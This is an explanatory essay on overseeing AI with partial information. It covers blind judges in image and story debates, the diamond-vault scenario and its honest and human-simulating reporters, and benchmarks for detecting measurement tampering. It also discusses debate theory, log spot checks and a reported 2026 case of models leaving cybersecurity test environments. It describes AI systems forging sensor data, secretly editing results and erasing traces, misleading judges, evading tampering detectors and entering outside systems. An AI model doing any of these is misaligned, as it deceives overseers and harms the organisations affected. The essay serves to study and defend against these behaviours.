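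The debaters were also honest, meaning that each defended the answer it had given before the debate. Their false statements came from misreading the image or reasoning badly about it, and such mistakes are often detectable. For example, a model that misreads a map may contradict itself in the next round, as both did over New Jersey and Georgia. More capable models would probably contradict themselves less, even when they were wrong. A deceptive model could also write a false description to match its argument, and Adhikari and Lapata accept that eloquent descriptions of things not in the image can mislead the judge.

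Even if both models are honest, the judge also cannot correct mistakes they share, because it only sees the questions on which they disagree. The published figures for Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo-O on MME can be used to estimate how often this happens. Qwen2.5-VL, the better model, got about 406 of the 2,374 questions wrong. Molmo-O answered about 183 of those correctly, and the two models debated them. Both gave the same wrong answer on the other 223 or so, which means the judge had no chance to correct more than half of Qwen2.5-VL's errors.

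### The same judge with and without the source

If a large text-only judge and a small vision model perform differently, the gap could come from their ability or from their access to the image. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho separated the two by giving each judge the same prompt twice, once with the source material and once without it. Their judges were language models checking text for errors. Nobody argued with the judges or answered their questions, so the results measure what a blind judge can do before any debate.

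In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found no fault with it in three attempts, but the same judge caught the error when it was also shown the passages.

Kumar and colleagues ran a larger comparison on 1,100 claims with known labels. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims that a judge flags and the share of good claims that it leaves alone. Random guessing would score 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the documents it still scored far below the cheapest judge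 with them.

Ability may still have helped the judge in the image debates, because knowledge and reasoning can replace a picture of a saccharin molecule. But a judge can't use them to work out what is written in a particular passage about building costs. An able overseer will probably do well without the data when the answer follows from general knowledge, and badly when it depends on one specific reading in the data.

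The study also tested two of the cues that a blind judge relies on:

- **Internal consistency.** The researchers added a tool that looked for contradictions within each answer. False alarms fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but the share of real errors that the judge found also fell, from 65% to 30%. Most of the errors contradicted the source and nothing else.
- **Prior knowledge.** On one set of questions, a judge that saw only the answers wrongly flagged 20% of the correct ones. When it also saw the questions, it flagged 54%. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to form its own answer and then mark down anything different. The wording of the two prompts also differed, so they could not confirm this.

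Partial access to the source can still be useful. When the judge received only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the material, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source. Someone still has to select those sentences, and here the experimenters' software did so with access to the full source.

Kumar and colleagues recorded their predictions before testing them, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the thresholds they had set. Most of the failures were predictions of exact quantities. The gap between judges with and without the source persisted across several datasets, though it was small for some long documents and dialogues.

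### Acting on the verdicts

Overseers usually want to use a verdict, for example to train the model or to send the work back for revision. Adhikari and Lapata used verdicts for training. They had the judge model turn each of its verdicts into a short explanation, written as though it had seen the image, and trained four vision-language models on these explanations. They trained each model on two of the benchmarks and tested it on the third.

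Training on explanations from debates raised overall accuracy by 4.2 to 7.8 points. Two of the models that improved, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, had not taken part in any debate. But the gains were uneven, and Qwen2-VL fell from 56.7% to 53.0% on MathVista. The overall figures also weight each benchmark by its size, so MME's yes/no questions make up 63% of them. The preprint weighted the three benchmarks equally and trained only two models, on a slightly different mix of data. It reported gains of 6.8 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 4.3 for LLaVA-OneVision, whose published gain is 7.8.

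These gains are surprising because about two in five of the judge's verdicts were wrong and the training data included all the disagreements. The models may have benefited from seeing worked explanations, whether or not the conclusions were right. Explanations from consultancies, where the judge was less accurate, also helped three of the four models. For LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, the results were within about a point of those from debate explanations. But consultancy explanations lowered LLaVA-1.5's overall accuracy by 5.6 points, so the quality of the verdicts did matter for the weakest model.

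Revision went worse. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using a judge's complaints. On a question-answering test where the judge saw the question and the answer but not the source, accuracy fell from 77% to 73%, about the same as when they simply told the model to revise. With a different judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, accuracy fell by 7.3 points when the judge couldn't see the source and rose by 15.7 points when it could.

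The judge's feedback did more damage on a test of following instructions about things like length and format. The judge saw only the response, not the instructions, and its feedback cut the share of requirements met from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without any feedback raised the share to 87%. In a smaller follow-up, the judge saw the user's request but not the specific requirements, and its feedback still lowered the share by 8 percentage points.

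Training draws on thousands of verdicts, so wrong ones may partly cancel out. But when the model revises an answer using the verdict on that answer, a false complaint can ruin correct work. In the main instruction test, the judge's feedback led the model to meet 90 requirements it had missed and break 331 it had met. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the broken ones. The other 146 were side effects of changes the model made in response to other complaints.

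## The camera feed in eliciting latent knowledge

In the scenario from Christiano and colleagues, the person guarding the diamond has a clear picture, but it could still show the diamond after it is gone. The image debates withheld the picture from the judge, which reproduces some of that person's problem but not the risk that the picture is forged.

### A good picture and no diamond

The vault is a building full of sensors and devices for detecting and stopping thieves. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the devices, so an AI operates them. The AI chooses its actions in three steps.

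1. A predictor takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would show next if the AI took those actions.
2. People watch predicted videos and judge how good the outcome looks. Another model learns to predict their judgments.
3. A search goes through many sequences of actions, and the AI carries out the one whose predicted video gets the best rating.

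As an invented example, suppose the search compares a million plans. A hundred of them would stop the thief, and the best of these scores 0.97 out of 1, because the struggle leaves the diamond slightly out of place. One other plan lets the thief take the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. Its video scores 0.99, so the AI carries it out. Nobody designed the system to deceive its owner, but it ranks plans by how the video looks. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, a later post from the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, warns of this outcome if tampering with sensors is easier than achieving the real goal.

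The owner sees the camera feed and can also have the full list of actions, but cannot tell whether the feed is accurate or what the more complicated actions did. The predictor has only the same video and actions, but it can predict that the screen will keep showing a diamond because it can work out that the actions put a photograph in front of the camera. So the vault example mainly involves an interpretation gap, unlike the image debates, which involve an access gap.

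More cameras would help, especially if they were pointed at each other. Christiano and colleagues recommend adding them but do not want to depend on them, because a capable enough AI might find plans that fool every camera. They also think it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

### Two ways to answer the owner's questions

Christiano and colleagues suggest asking the AI instead. If the predictor can forecast what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, its calculations must somehow reflect the tampering. They therefore imagine giving the predictor an extra output, called a reporter, that uses the same calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on cases that people can label with confidence. For example, they could let a weak AI run the vault,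 so that any tampering would be obvious.

This training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's internal record of what happened into human terms. The predictor might record what occupies every point in space, while the owner thinks in terms of places like "in the vault" or "in a thief's bag". The direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and names the place that contains them. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

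| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the video is true | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A weak AI hides a theft behind an obvious photograph | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A strong AI hides a theft so well that nobody could notice | "Gone" | "Safe" |

The owner needs the reporter for the bottom row, but only the top three rows can appear in training with reliable labels, and the two reporters give identical answers on those rows.

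Christiano and colleagues used a kind of game to look for ways to favour the direct translator. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" looks for a plausible case in which it fails. One such case is enough to reject the method. The researchers chose this strict standard because a method that works on today's systems might fail on stronger ones before anyone had time to replace it.

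One proposal is to take the labels from a person who operates the vault and tries to fool other people. Suppose people could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them, while an observer checks three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer is penalized for answering wrongly. A reporter that checks for all one hundred flaws answers correctly, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

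Another proposal, directly relevant to blind judges, is to use debate or similar methods to teach people what the AI has learned. Christiano and colleagues grant that such methods might work as intended, with honest assistants that explain their findings as well as they can. But they object that training a model to predict how proteins fold may take much less computing power than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. If computing power is fixed, the predictor might then use facts that no assistant has managed to teach anybody. By this standard, even a perfect score for debate with blind judges would not solve the vault problem. It would still be good evidence about the many cases in which the relevant facts are easy to explain, and most real oversight may consist of such cases.

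Other proposals penalise features that a human simulator would probably have. A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, so developers could penalise complexity, but translating from a very large predictor might be even more complex. Developers could also penalise reporters that wait for the predictor's final output. If a thief puts up a fake screen that tears an hour later, the direct translator can report the theft at once, while the simulator has to wait to find out whether the owner will notice the tear. This penalty fails against a thief who steals only when detection is impossible, because the simulator can then tell early that the owner will suspect nothing.

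All of this assumes that something in the predictor's calculations corresponds to a diamond. An ontology is the set of things and properties someone uses to describe the world, and *ontology mismatch* means that the AI's set differs from ours. A simple example is an AI that represents only atoms while its owner thinks about solid objects. Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy cases in which the AI's internal categories match no concept people would recognise. Someone with a complete printout of the predictor would then not know which numbers to check to see whether the diamond was safe. Image debates avoid this difficulty because people chose the questions, so the models had to discuss cars, maps and molecules, for which they and the judge share ordinary words.

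### What the theorems prove

Friedl and colleagues state the two-reporter problem mathematically. They call the human simulator an "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator that scores the answers could be a program. An answer earns 1 point if it matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. An agent is *robustly capable* if it earns the highest expected score in every situation considered. Its answer is honest if it gives the value that the agent itself considers most likely.

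Their Theorem 5.1 concerns evaluators who make *learnable mistakes* in training, meaning that in some cases the most likely truth, given everything the agent observes, differs from the most likely verdict. With such evaluators, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. This follows because the score depends on matching the verdict, so an agent that gives the true answer where truth and verdict predictably differ does not earn the highest score.

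Theorem 5.2, the result behind the weather station example, shows that correct feedback does not guarantee an honest agent. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances, and that the training method does not favor any of the agents that are robustly capable in training over the others. Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator.

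Suppose the vault's owner labels 1,000 training videos. The results depend on the owner's mistakes:

- **Learnable mistakes.** In 30 videos a photograph hides a theft, and the owner labels them "safe". The direct translator matches 970 labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator.
- **Random mistakes.** The owner gets tired and mislabels about 30 videos, with no pattern that any agent could learn. The best policy is then to give the true answer every time and match about 970.
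- **No mistakes.** Both reporters match all 1,000 labels, and the scores give no reason to prefer either.

For their theorems, Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which sets ontology mismatch aside, and that the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes. Theorem 5.1 also covers only "almost all" environments in which the agent makes a single decision, the best policy depends on the circumstances, and the agent's answer affects its score directly, without changing anything else the score depends on. The last condition fits a reporter that only answers questions, but not the rest of the vault's AI, whose actions change both the room and the video that people rate.

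Theorem 5.2 does not rule out training methods that do favor honest agents, perhaps by examining a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues do not offer such a method, but they suggest interpretability research, which studies those workings, as a possible source of feedback.

Theorem 5.1 points to a risk in rewarding models according to a blind judge's verdicts. A judge without the image makes mistakes that a model with the image could probably learn to predict. For instance, the judge in Adhikari and Lapata's debates gave higher marks for detail, so a debater could learn which invented details the judge would accept. The debaters in that experiment received no reward for winning, so its accuracy figures don't show how they would have argued if trained with that reward.

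### Comparing the vault with a blind judge

| | The vault's owner | The blind judge in the image debates |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A video of the room and a list of actions | The debaters' descriptions and arguments |
| Missing knowledge | Whether the video is true and what the actions did | What the image shows |
| Who could falsify the evidence | The AI, by tampering with the camera or replacing the diamond | The debaters, by misdescribing the image, which they cannot alter |
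| Questions | The owner can ask the reporter anything | The judge can question a consultant for two rounds but cannot question debaters |
| Ground truth | People can label easy cases only | The benchmark has an answer for every question |

The vault's owner and the blind judge are most alike in having to rely on what a better-informed system reports. If the vault's reporter gives a false answer that fits everything else the owner knows, the owner is no more likely to catch it than the judge is to catch a false but consistent description.

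The image debates leave out the forged camera feed, because nobody doctors the images in these benchmarks. They also leave out the effect of seeing a false picture. A blind judge resembles an owner who has stopped trusting the screen and relies entirely on the AI's answers. But an owner whose screen shows a diamond may not believe a reporter's answer that the diamond is gone. The debates did not test this, because the judges saw no images and debaters never had to contradict what a judge saw.

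An experimenter could add this conflict by showing the judge an image that is sometimes doctored, while the debaters always see the original. The judge would then have to decide when to trust a debater over the image. If judges usually trusted the image, the accuracy of blind judges would overstate how much debate could help the vault's owner.

### An experiment with false measurements

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built an experiment around the missing forgery. In measurement tampering, an AI makes sensors or tests report success without achieving the outcome they are meant to measure. The researchers created four sets of texts, each with several yes/no measurements of some outcome. When every measurement is positive, they call the case a *real positive* if the outcome occurred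 and a *fake positive* if it did not.

| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Example of a fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | After a "protector" and a "robber" have each run some Python code, a list still contains a diamond object | The greatest shine and hardness in the list, and its printed contents | The robber removes the diamond. The protector's code has left an equally hard rock and changed the other two measurements |
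| Generated stories | An AI in a story by GPT-4 really meets its profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | The AI plans to build a fake bank website and invent transactions |
| Text properties | A passage meets the last condition on a list, which triggers three edits | Whether the edited passage has positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film | Other conditions on the list trigger similar edits |
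| Function correctness | A program does what its description requires | The results of test cases | A function for adding two numbers just doubles the first, and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

Each dataset has a trusted part, in which the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, in which some measurements are wrong but are not labeled as wrong in the training data. The diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones. About 2,000 of the untrusted examples are fake positives and 8,000 are real positives.

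Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements from the text, like the predictor in the vault. They then tried to turn it into a detector that separates real positives from fake ones, without training on the true answers. The difficulty is the same as with the two reporters. A detector might learn to recognise a diamond, or it might learn to recognise cases where all the measurements will be positive, and both detectors would give the same answers on the trusted examples.

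Their measure of success was the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen real positive a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. They compared two simple baselines, which further trained the whole model on measurements from the trusted examples alone or from all the examples, with several more elaborate techniques:

- **Probing for evidence of tampering.** In some untrusted examples the measurements disagree, perhaps because the list still has a diamond's hardness but its printed contents include no diamond. Roger and colleagues took this as a sign that something like tampering had happened. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to tell these examples from trusted ones. They hoped that it would also react to tampering that had fooled every measurement.
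- **Dirtiness probing.** This probe learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones. It works if fake positives look stranger than real positives do.
- **Probing after concept erasure.** The researchers removed the information in the activations that most directly showed whether all the measurements would be positive. They then trained a probe on the trusted examples, which had to find some other signal, ideally the diamond itself.
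- **Exclusion fine-tuning.** The model learns to predict whether all the measurements will be positive, but this part of its training leaves out untrusted examples with a negative measurement. The aim is to keep it from basing that prediction on signs of tampering with individual measurements.

On the diamond dataset, four techniques beat both baselines. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how well these did, writing in one place that none came close to a probe trained on the true answers and in another that all four nearly matched it. On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best but was far from perfect, while the baselines either failed to separate the fakes from the real cases or tended to rank the fakes higher. The same probing technique beat the baselines on text properties but did not come close to a probe trained on the true answers. No technique beat the baselines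 on function correctness.

The last result is the most discouraging, because checking a program that an AI has written is already a practical problem. It is also hard to interpret. The model was only moderately good at predicting test results, scoring 0.77 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, compared with 0.97 for the measurements in the diamond dataset. The function dataset also involves no real tampering. The function is wrong in a way that the tests fail to catch, so a technique has no failed attempts at tampering to learn from. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that both this dataset and text properties lack strong evidence of failed tampering, and consider them less realistic as a result.

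The experiment also leaves out important parts of the vault scenario. Roger and colleagues wrote the false measurements into fixed datasets and did not train any AI to tamper or to avoid detection. The detector works directly on the model's activations, so no judge hears arguments or asks questions. Image debates study such exchanges but lack the forged evidence that this experiment includes.

In later work, agents have more opportunity to forge the data themselves. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes a test in which an agent compares a traditional algorithm with an AI model, using a results file it can edit. The traditional algorithm scores higher, and the test checks whether the agent secretly raises the AI model's score, erases the traces of its edit and recommends the AI model in its report. An overseer who received that report,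 much like the vault's owner, would have readable but false data. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines agents that rewrite parts of the software they run in, where one act of tampering can carry over into every later version.

### Is tampering easier to detect than other errors?

In *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, Greenblatt (2023) argues that tampering may be easier to detect than supervisors' mistakes in general. Weak-to-strong generalization means training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels, hoping it will do better than the labels. In the tampering case, the supervisor's measurements would be good enough if nobody interfered with them. Researchers can therefore ignore innocent mistakes and look for interference, which Greenblatt expects to have two distinctive features.

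Failed attempts at tampering may leave evidence. If an AI hacks only one of two cameras, one shows a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. If it honestly tries to protect the diamond and fails, both show an empty pedestal. Successful tampering may also be detectable, because the cameras agree for a different reason. Normally both show a diamond because there is one, but after successful tampering they agree because something put the same false image on both. A model that predicts the videos accurately may represent these causes differently, and a probe could pick up the difference even though the videos look the same. This would be an advantage over a blind judge, who can compare statements but has no access to the calculations behind them.

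The argument works only with several measurements, or one rich measurement such as a video, because a single yes/no reading cannot be inconsistent with itself. Roger and colleagues call their optimism speculative, and Greenblatt admits that there is still no precise definition of the right structure for a dataset. Such a definition matters because, in the function dataset, tests that miss a bug and tests that someone has disabled can both produce a row of passes.

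The most serious objection in the comments on Greenblatt's post is that penalising an AI whenever a detector finds tampering also trains it to tamper without being caught. One commenter expects that a smart enough AI will eventually learn to avoid detection instead of learning not to tamper. Someone replied that they hoped detectors could keep up with stronger models because they use the models' own internal structure. The 2023 experiment did not test this, and there is reason to doubt it. The technique that did best on the stories learns from botched tampering, and an AI that became good at tampering would produce fewer botched examples.

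Another objection is that there may be no clear boundary between tampering and doing the job well. If users rate an AI's answers, pleasing them can gradually become manipulating them, and penalising obvious manipulation may just lead to subtler manipulation. One commenter adds that training would discourage the AI from forming the clear internal distinction between the two that a probe would need. A defender of the approach accepts that some cases are unclear but thinks that, with enough measurements, the remaining errors would not be catastrophic. The objection is stronger for overseers who rely on an AI's statements than for those who rely on cameras, because a fake image is plainly tampering, while a debater who mentions only the facts that favour its side has not falsified anything.

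A third group of doubts is about whether the problem needs special techniques. One commenter thinks that an AI rewarded for good behaviour from the start is unlikely to stumble on direct tampering with its reward, and that developers should shut it down if it does. The reply is that developers will want AIs to find creative strategies, and that it is hard to encourage this while keeping them from ever trying to tamper. Another commenter expects language models to understand people well enough to judge what counts as cheating and explain it to them. The reply is that simply asking might indeed work even for quite powerful models, but that if, for example, an AI designed useful proteins by principles no human understands, people could not check its explanations. They would again need to know whether it was reporting what it had worked out or what they would find convincing.

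## Records too long to read and the value of spot checks

The vault's owner can see the whole screen and still not know whether to believe it. An overseer with a long log can usually believe what they read, but their access to the data is partial because they only have time to read a little of it.

In the earlier example, an overseer could read 100 lines of a 10,000-line log. If they pick lines at random and *k* lines record something wrong, the chance that they read at least one of those is about 1 − 0.99^*k*. That is 1% for a single bad line, about 40% for 50 bad lines and about 95% for 300. Random spot checks are therefore good at finding faults that an agent commits often, but they will probably miss a fault that it commits once, even one as serious as deleting a customer database, which may leave only a single line in the log.

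An overseer who cannot read a whole log can still easily find a single bad line if someone who has read the log points to it. A fully blind judge has a budget of zero checks, so it cannot open that line or sample the log. Modeling the overseer this way makes the overseer's position look worse than it is, at least if the overseer checks the right things. A few checks on badly chosen claims can mislead the overseer.

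For some questions, a small spot check on its own seems no better than none. If an agent makes a million payments and reports the total, an overseer who checks a hundred of them learns almost nothing about whether the total is exact. Debate could in theory let the overseer settle even this question by reading only a few lines of the record.

### A few pixels of a digit

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a safety method in *AI safety via debate*, which included an experiment where the judge had only partial access to the data. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the judge was an image classifier they had trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two players saw the whole digit. One argued for the true label and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, four or six in total. The players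 could choose which pixels to reveal but could not change them.

The table gives the percentage of digits that the judge got right.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate in which the liar can change its label | Debate in which the liar must name its label first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

The judge did far better with four well-chosen pixels than with six random ones, provided that the liar had to commit to a label. The comparison is reasonably fair, even though the judge chose among ten digits in the first column and between two in the last, which would normally inflate the last column's results. The liar could try all nine false labels and won if any of them worked, which offsets that advantage. The players were search programs that tried thousands of moves against the judge. An AI that argues before a person cannot test its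 moves so thoroughly, and it may play worse whether it is honest or lying.

The liar still won about one game in nine with six pixels, even though every pixel it revealed was true. It was especially good at passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the players could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest player could not disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 has ink.

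They also state that all such schemes work only if whatever a debater reveals is genuine. For example, two people cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin.

In a second game, played only informally, two people argue before a judge about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. They can see the photograph and the judge cannot, but each may reveal one pixel, and one may be enough to settle the argument. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob replies that it is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would also be green just above or below the spot. Bob must now invent more facts, and sooner or later he has to make a claim about the colour of a particular pixel, which Alice can reveal. If Alice claims a colour and Bob does not use his own pixel to refute her, the judge can assume she is right. A judge who can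 see a revealed pixel can therefore accept many claims without checking them, but a fully blind judge cannot.

### Stories that the judge has little or no time to read

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers ran larger experiments on the long stories in QuALITY. They cut each question to two possible answers, so a judge who guessed would score 50%.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the judges were not blind. They were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. In one condition, they had only the story. In a second, they also had short quotes that hired writers had picked to support each answer, and they could click on a quote to see it in the text. In a third, they had the quotes and a written argument for each answer. The quotes made the workers more accurate, but adding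 the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because neither side replied to the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added a reply to each argument and gave judges up to five minutes per judgment. The judges still did no better than those who had the story and the quotes but no arguments.

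In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge. Their debaters were mostly students from New York University's debate team. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotes that the software verified as exact. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for every extra round. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) kept the hidden story and the verified quotes but used language models as debaters and both people and models as judges.

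| Study | Judge | Access to the story | Correct without arguments (%) | After consultancy (%) | After debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, with replies | People | Five minutes, plus selected quotes | 74.8 | – | 72.2 |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | Verified quotes only | – | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | People | Verified quotes only | – | 80 | 78 |
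| Khan and colleagues | People | Verified quotes only | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | Verified quotes only | 48 | 54 | 76 |

The studies used different judges and questions, and the judges in the first row could abstain, so the table does not show that judges do better when they cannot open the story. Excluding abstentions, the first-row judges scored about 81% without arguments and 78% with them.

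The early studies probably found no benefit from debate because the judges they used for comparison, who saw no arguments, still had the story and the most relevant quotes from it. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the judges who scored 60% had only the question and the two answers. This suggests that debate may help the overseer of a log mostly by finding the right lines. If so, a tool that lists the lines most relevant to each side could provide much of the same benefit.

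Judges needed to see little of the text. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, they saw on average 3.5% of a story, or about 970 characters. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study also had a fair idea of when they were right. In debates where they could not question the debaters, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. An overseer could accept the confident verdicts and spend their reading time on the rest.

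Research has since turned to judges who lack ability rather than information, and to training debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* surveys this work and notes Kenton and colleagues' finding that when nothing is hidden from judges, they do not consistently do better with debate than when they answer alone.

### What a verified quote can expose

Khan and colleagues instructed their judges to trust only quotes that software had verified against the story. They point out that without this check, a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is correct, and a judge who cannot read the real story would never find out. Their tool, like the one Kenton and colleagues used, exposes invented quotes but not a misleading selection of genuine ones.

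A debate in Parrish and colleagues' paper shows the difference. A spaceship has captured some people, and the question is what its main concern is. The right answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, while the wrong answer has them delivered unharmed to bounty hunters who are after them.

1. Both sides quote the same line, in which the ship says that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The quote is genuine, so a verification tool would pass it for both.
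2. The side with the right answer uses the line to show what the ship's orders are. The other side argues that bounty hunters typically want their captives undamaged, so the masters are probably bounty hunters.
3. In the reply, the side with the right answer quotes another line, in which the ship explains that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you". This makes bounty hunters unlikely.

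A judge who had heard only the wrong side would have had a genuine quote, a plausible reading of it and no reason to suspect that another line mattered. In experiments by Michael and colleagues, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant in 52% of the wrong verdicts after human consultancies. In a debate, an opponent can supply that evidence, but only if they find it. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.

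The side with the right answer also said that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A quote can't prove that, but a search of the whole text could, if the judge trusted the search software. People overseeing an agent often want to know that something did not happen, so such a search may be more useful to them than quotes.

The image equivalent of a verified quote is a crop that trusted software takes from the original and shows with its position. In Adhikari and Lapata's debate about minivans, a crop showing a second minivan would have exposed a false count, but a crop showing only one would not have ruled out another elsewhere in the image. Their judge could not process images, so it would also have needed a program to describe the crop in words, and a reason to trust that program.

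For the power plant's sensor stream, the software would fetch the recorded value for a named sensor at a given time, so a model could no longer invent a reading. The model could still quote readings from ten normal minutes and leave out the minute when the pump's temperature jumped. The operator could catch that omission by asking the software for the day's highest reading. But a false reading from a broken or altered sensor would still pass the check.

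### How little a judge could read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how much a judge has to read in the best case. In their model, a question is a function *f* that takes *n* bits of data and returns yes or no. Two debaters see the data, argue for opposite answers and may write as much as they like. The judge reads single bits of the data or the debate, and can choose each one based on the bits already read. The *debate query complexity* of *f*, written DQC(*f*), is the smallest number of bits the judge can read such that the debater with the right answer can always win, whatever the opponent does.

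A judge can settle a dispute over the total of the million payments by checking one addition. Suppose Alice says that the payments add up to exactly $5,204,310, and writes down the running total after each one. If her final figure is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, because a list that starts at zero and adds every payment correctly ends at the right total. Bob then points out a wrong step, and the judge reads that payment and the totals just before and after it to check the addition. If Bob cannot point to a wrong step, Alice wins.

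The same trick works for any calculation that a computer can do. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation, or gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. If there are *s* gates, the judge needs log₂ *s* bits to read which gate Bob means, and 3 more to read its result and its two inputs:

DQC(*f*) ≤ log₂ *s* + 3.

For a calculation with a billion gates, that comes to about 33 bits. If every bit of the data can affect the answer, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* of the data's *n* bits, or about 20 bits when *n* is a million.

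In their main theorem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log *n* can settle exactly the questions in a class called PSPACE/poly. Roughly, these are the questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, given some fixed advice for each size of input. Debates of reasonable length can settle exactly the same class, so a judge who reads very little loses none of debate's theoretical power. For a million bits, about 20 queries is the lower limit, and the guaranteed upper limit rises slowly with the size of the calculation. The paper's conclusion is therefore too generous in claiming that a million bits require only about 20 queries however complex the problem is.

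The argument behind the lower limit shows that debate alone cannot meet the condition that Kumar and colleagues set for blind judges. If two logs differ in one entry and require opposite verdicts, a liar arguing about either log can write whatever an honest debater would write about the other. The two debates can then be identical, so only a judge who opens the disputed entry can tell the logs apart.

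These results depend on strong assumptions:

- The debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the wrong step.
- Everyone knows exactly which function is in question. "Do the payments add up?" qualifies, but nobody can write down "Did the agent act in its user's interest?" as a circuit.
- The judge makes no mistakes in the final check, and the data is true.
- The cost is the number of bits read. A person may need an hour to understand one line of a log.

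Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open questions whether debates between real language models need as little reading as the theory predicts, and what happens if the debaters' computing power is limited.

### Reading every part but not the whole

An overseer can also keep to a budget by dividing the record among many readers. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, did this at OpenAI with GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary of the whole book was left. To train it, people chose the better of two summaries of the same passage or group. Each label would have cost more than 50 times as much if people had needed to read the entire book.

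At the lowest level, these people could read the full passage, so they were not blind. Higher up, they had only the summaries from the level below. If a passage summary leaves out that the butler had a key, a person judging the chapter summary cannot notice the omission. The finished summaries often omitted important details, and they matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of the books. The fully trained model's best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* starts with the 2008 election and skips the childhood, marriage and early career that a human summary covered.

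The method makes spot checks easy, because a reader who doubts a statement in the final summary can trace it down through the levels to the passage it came from. This doesn't help the reader find what the summary leaves out, and verified quotes have the same weakness.

Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need this procedure for books. Developers still face the same problem with their own agents' logs, and they too use models to do most of the reading.

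### How one developer searched its logs

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and by the next day had identified three incidents in which a Claude model had entered the systems of real organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

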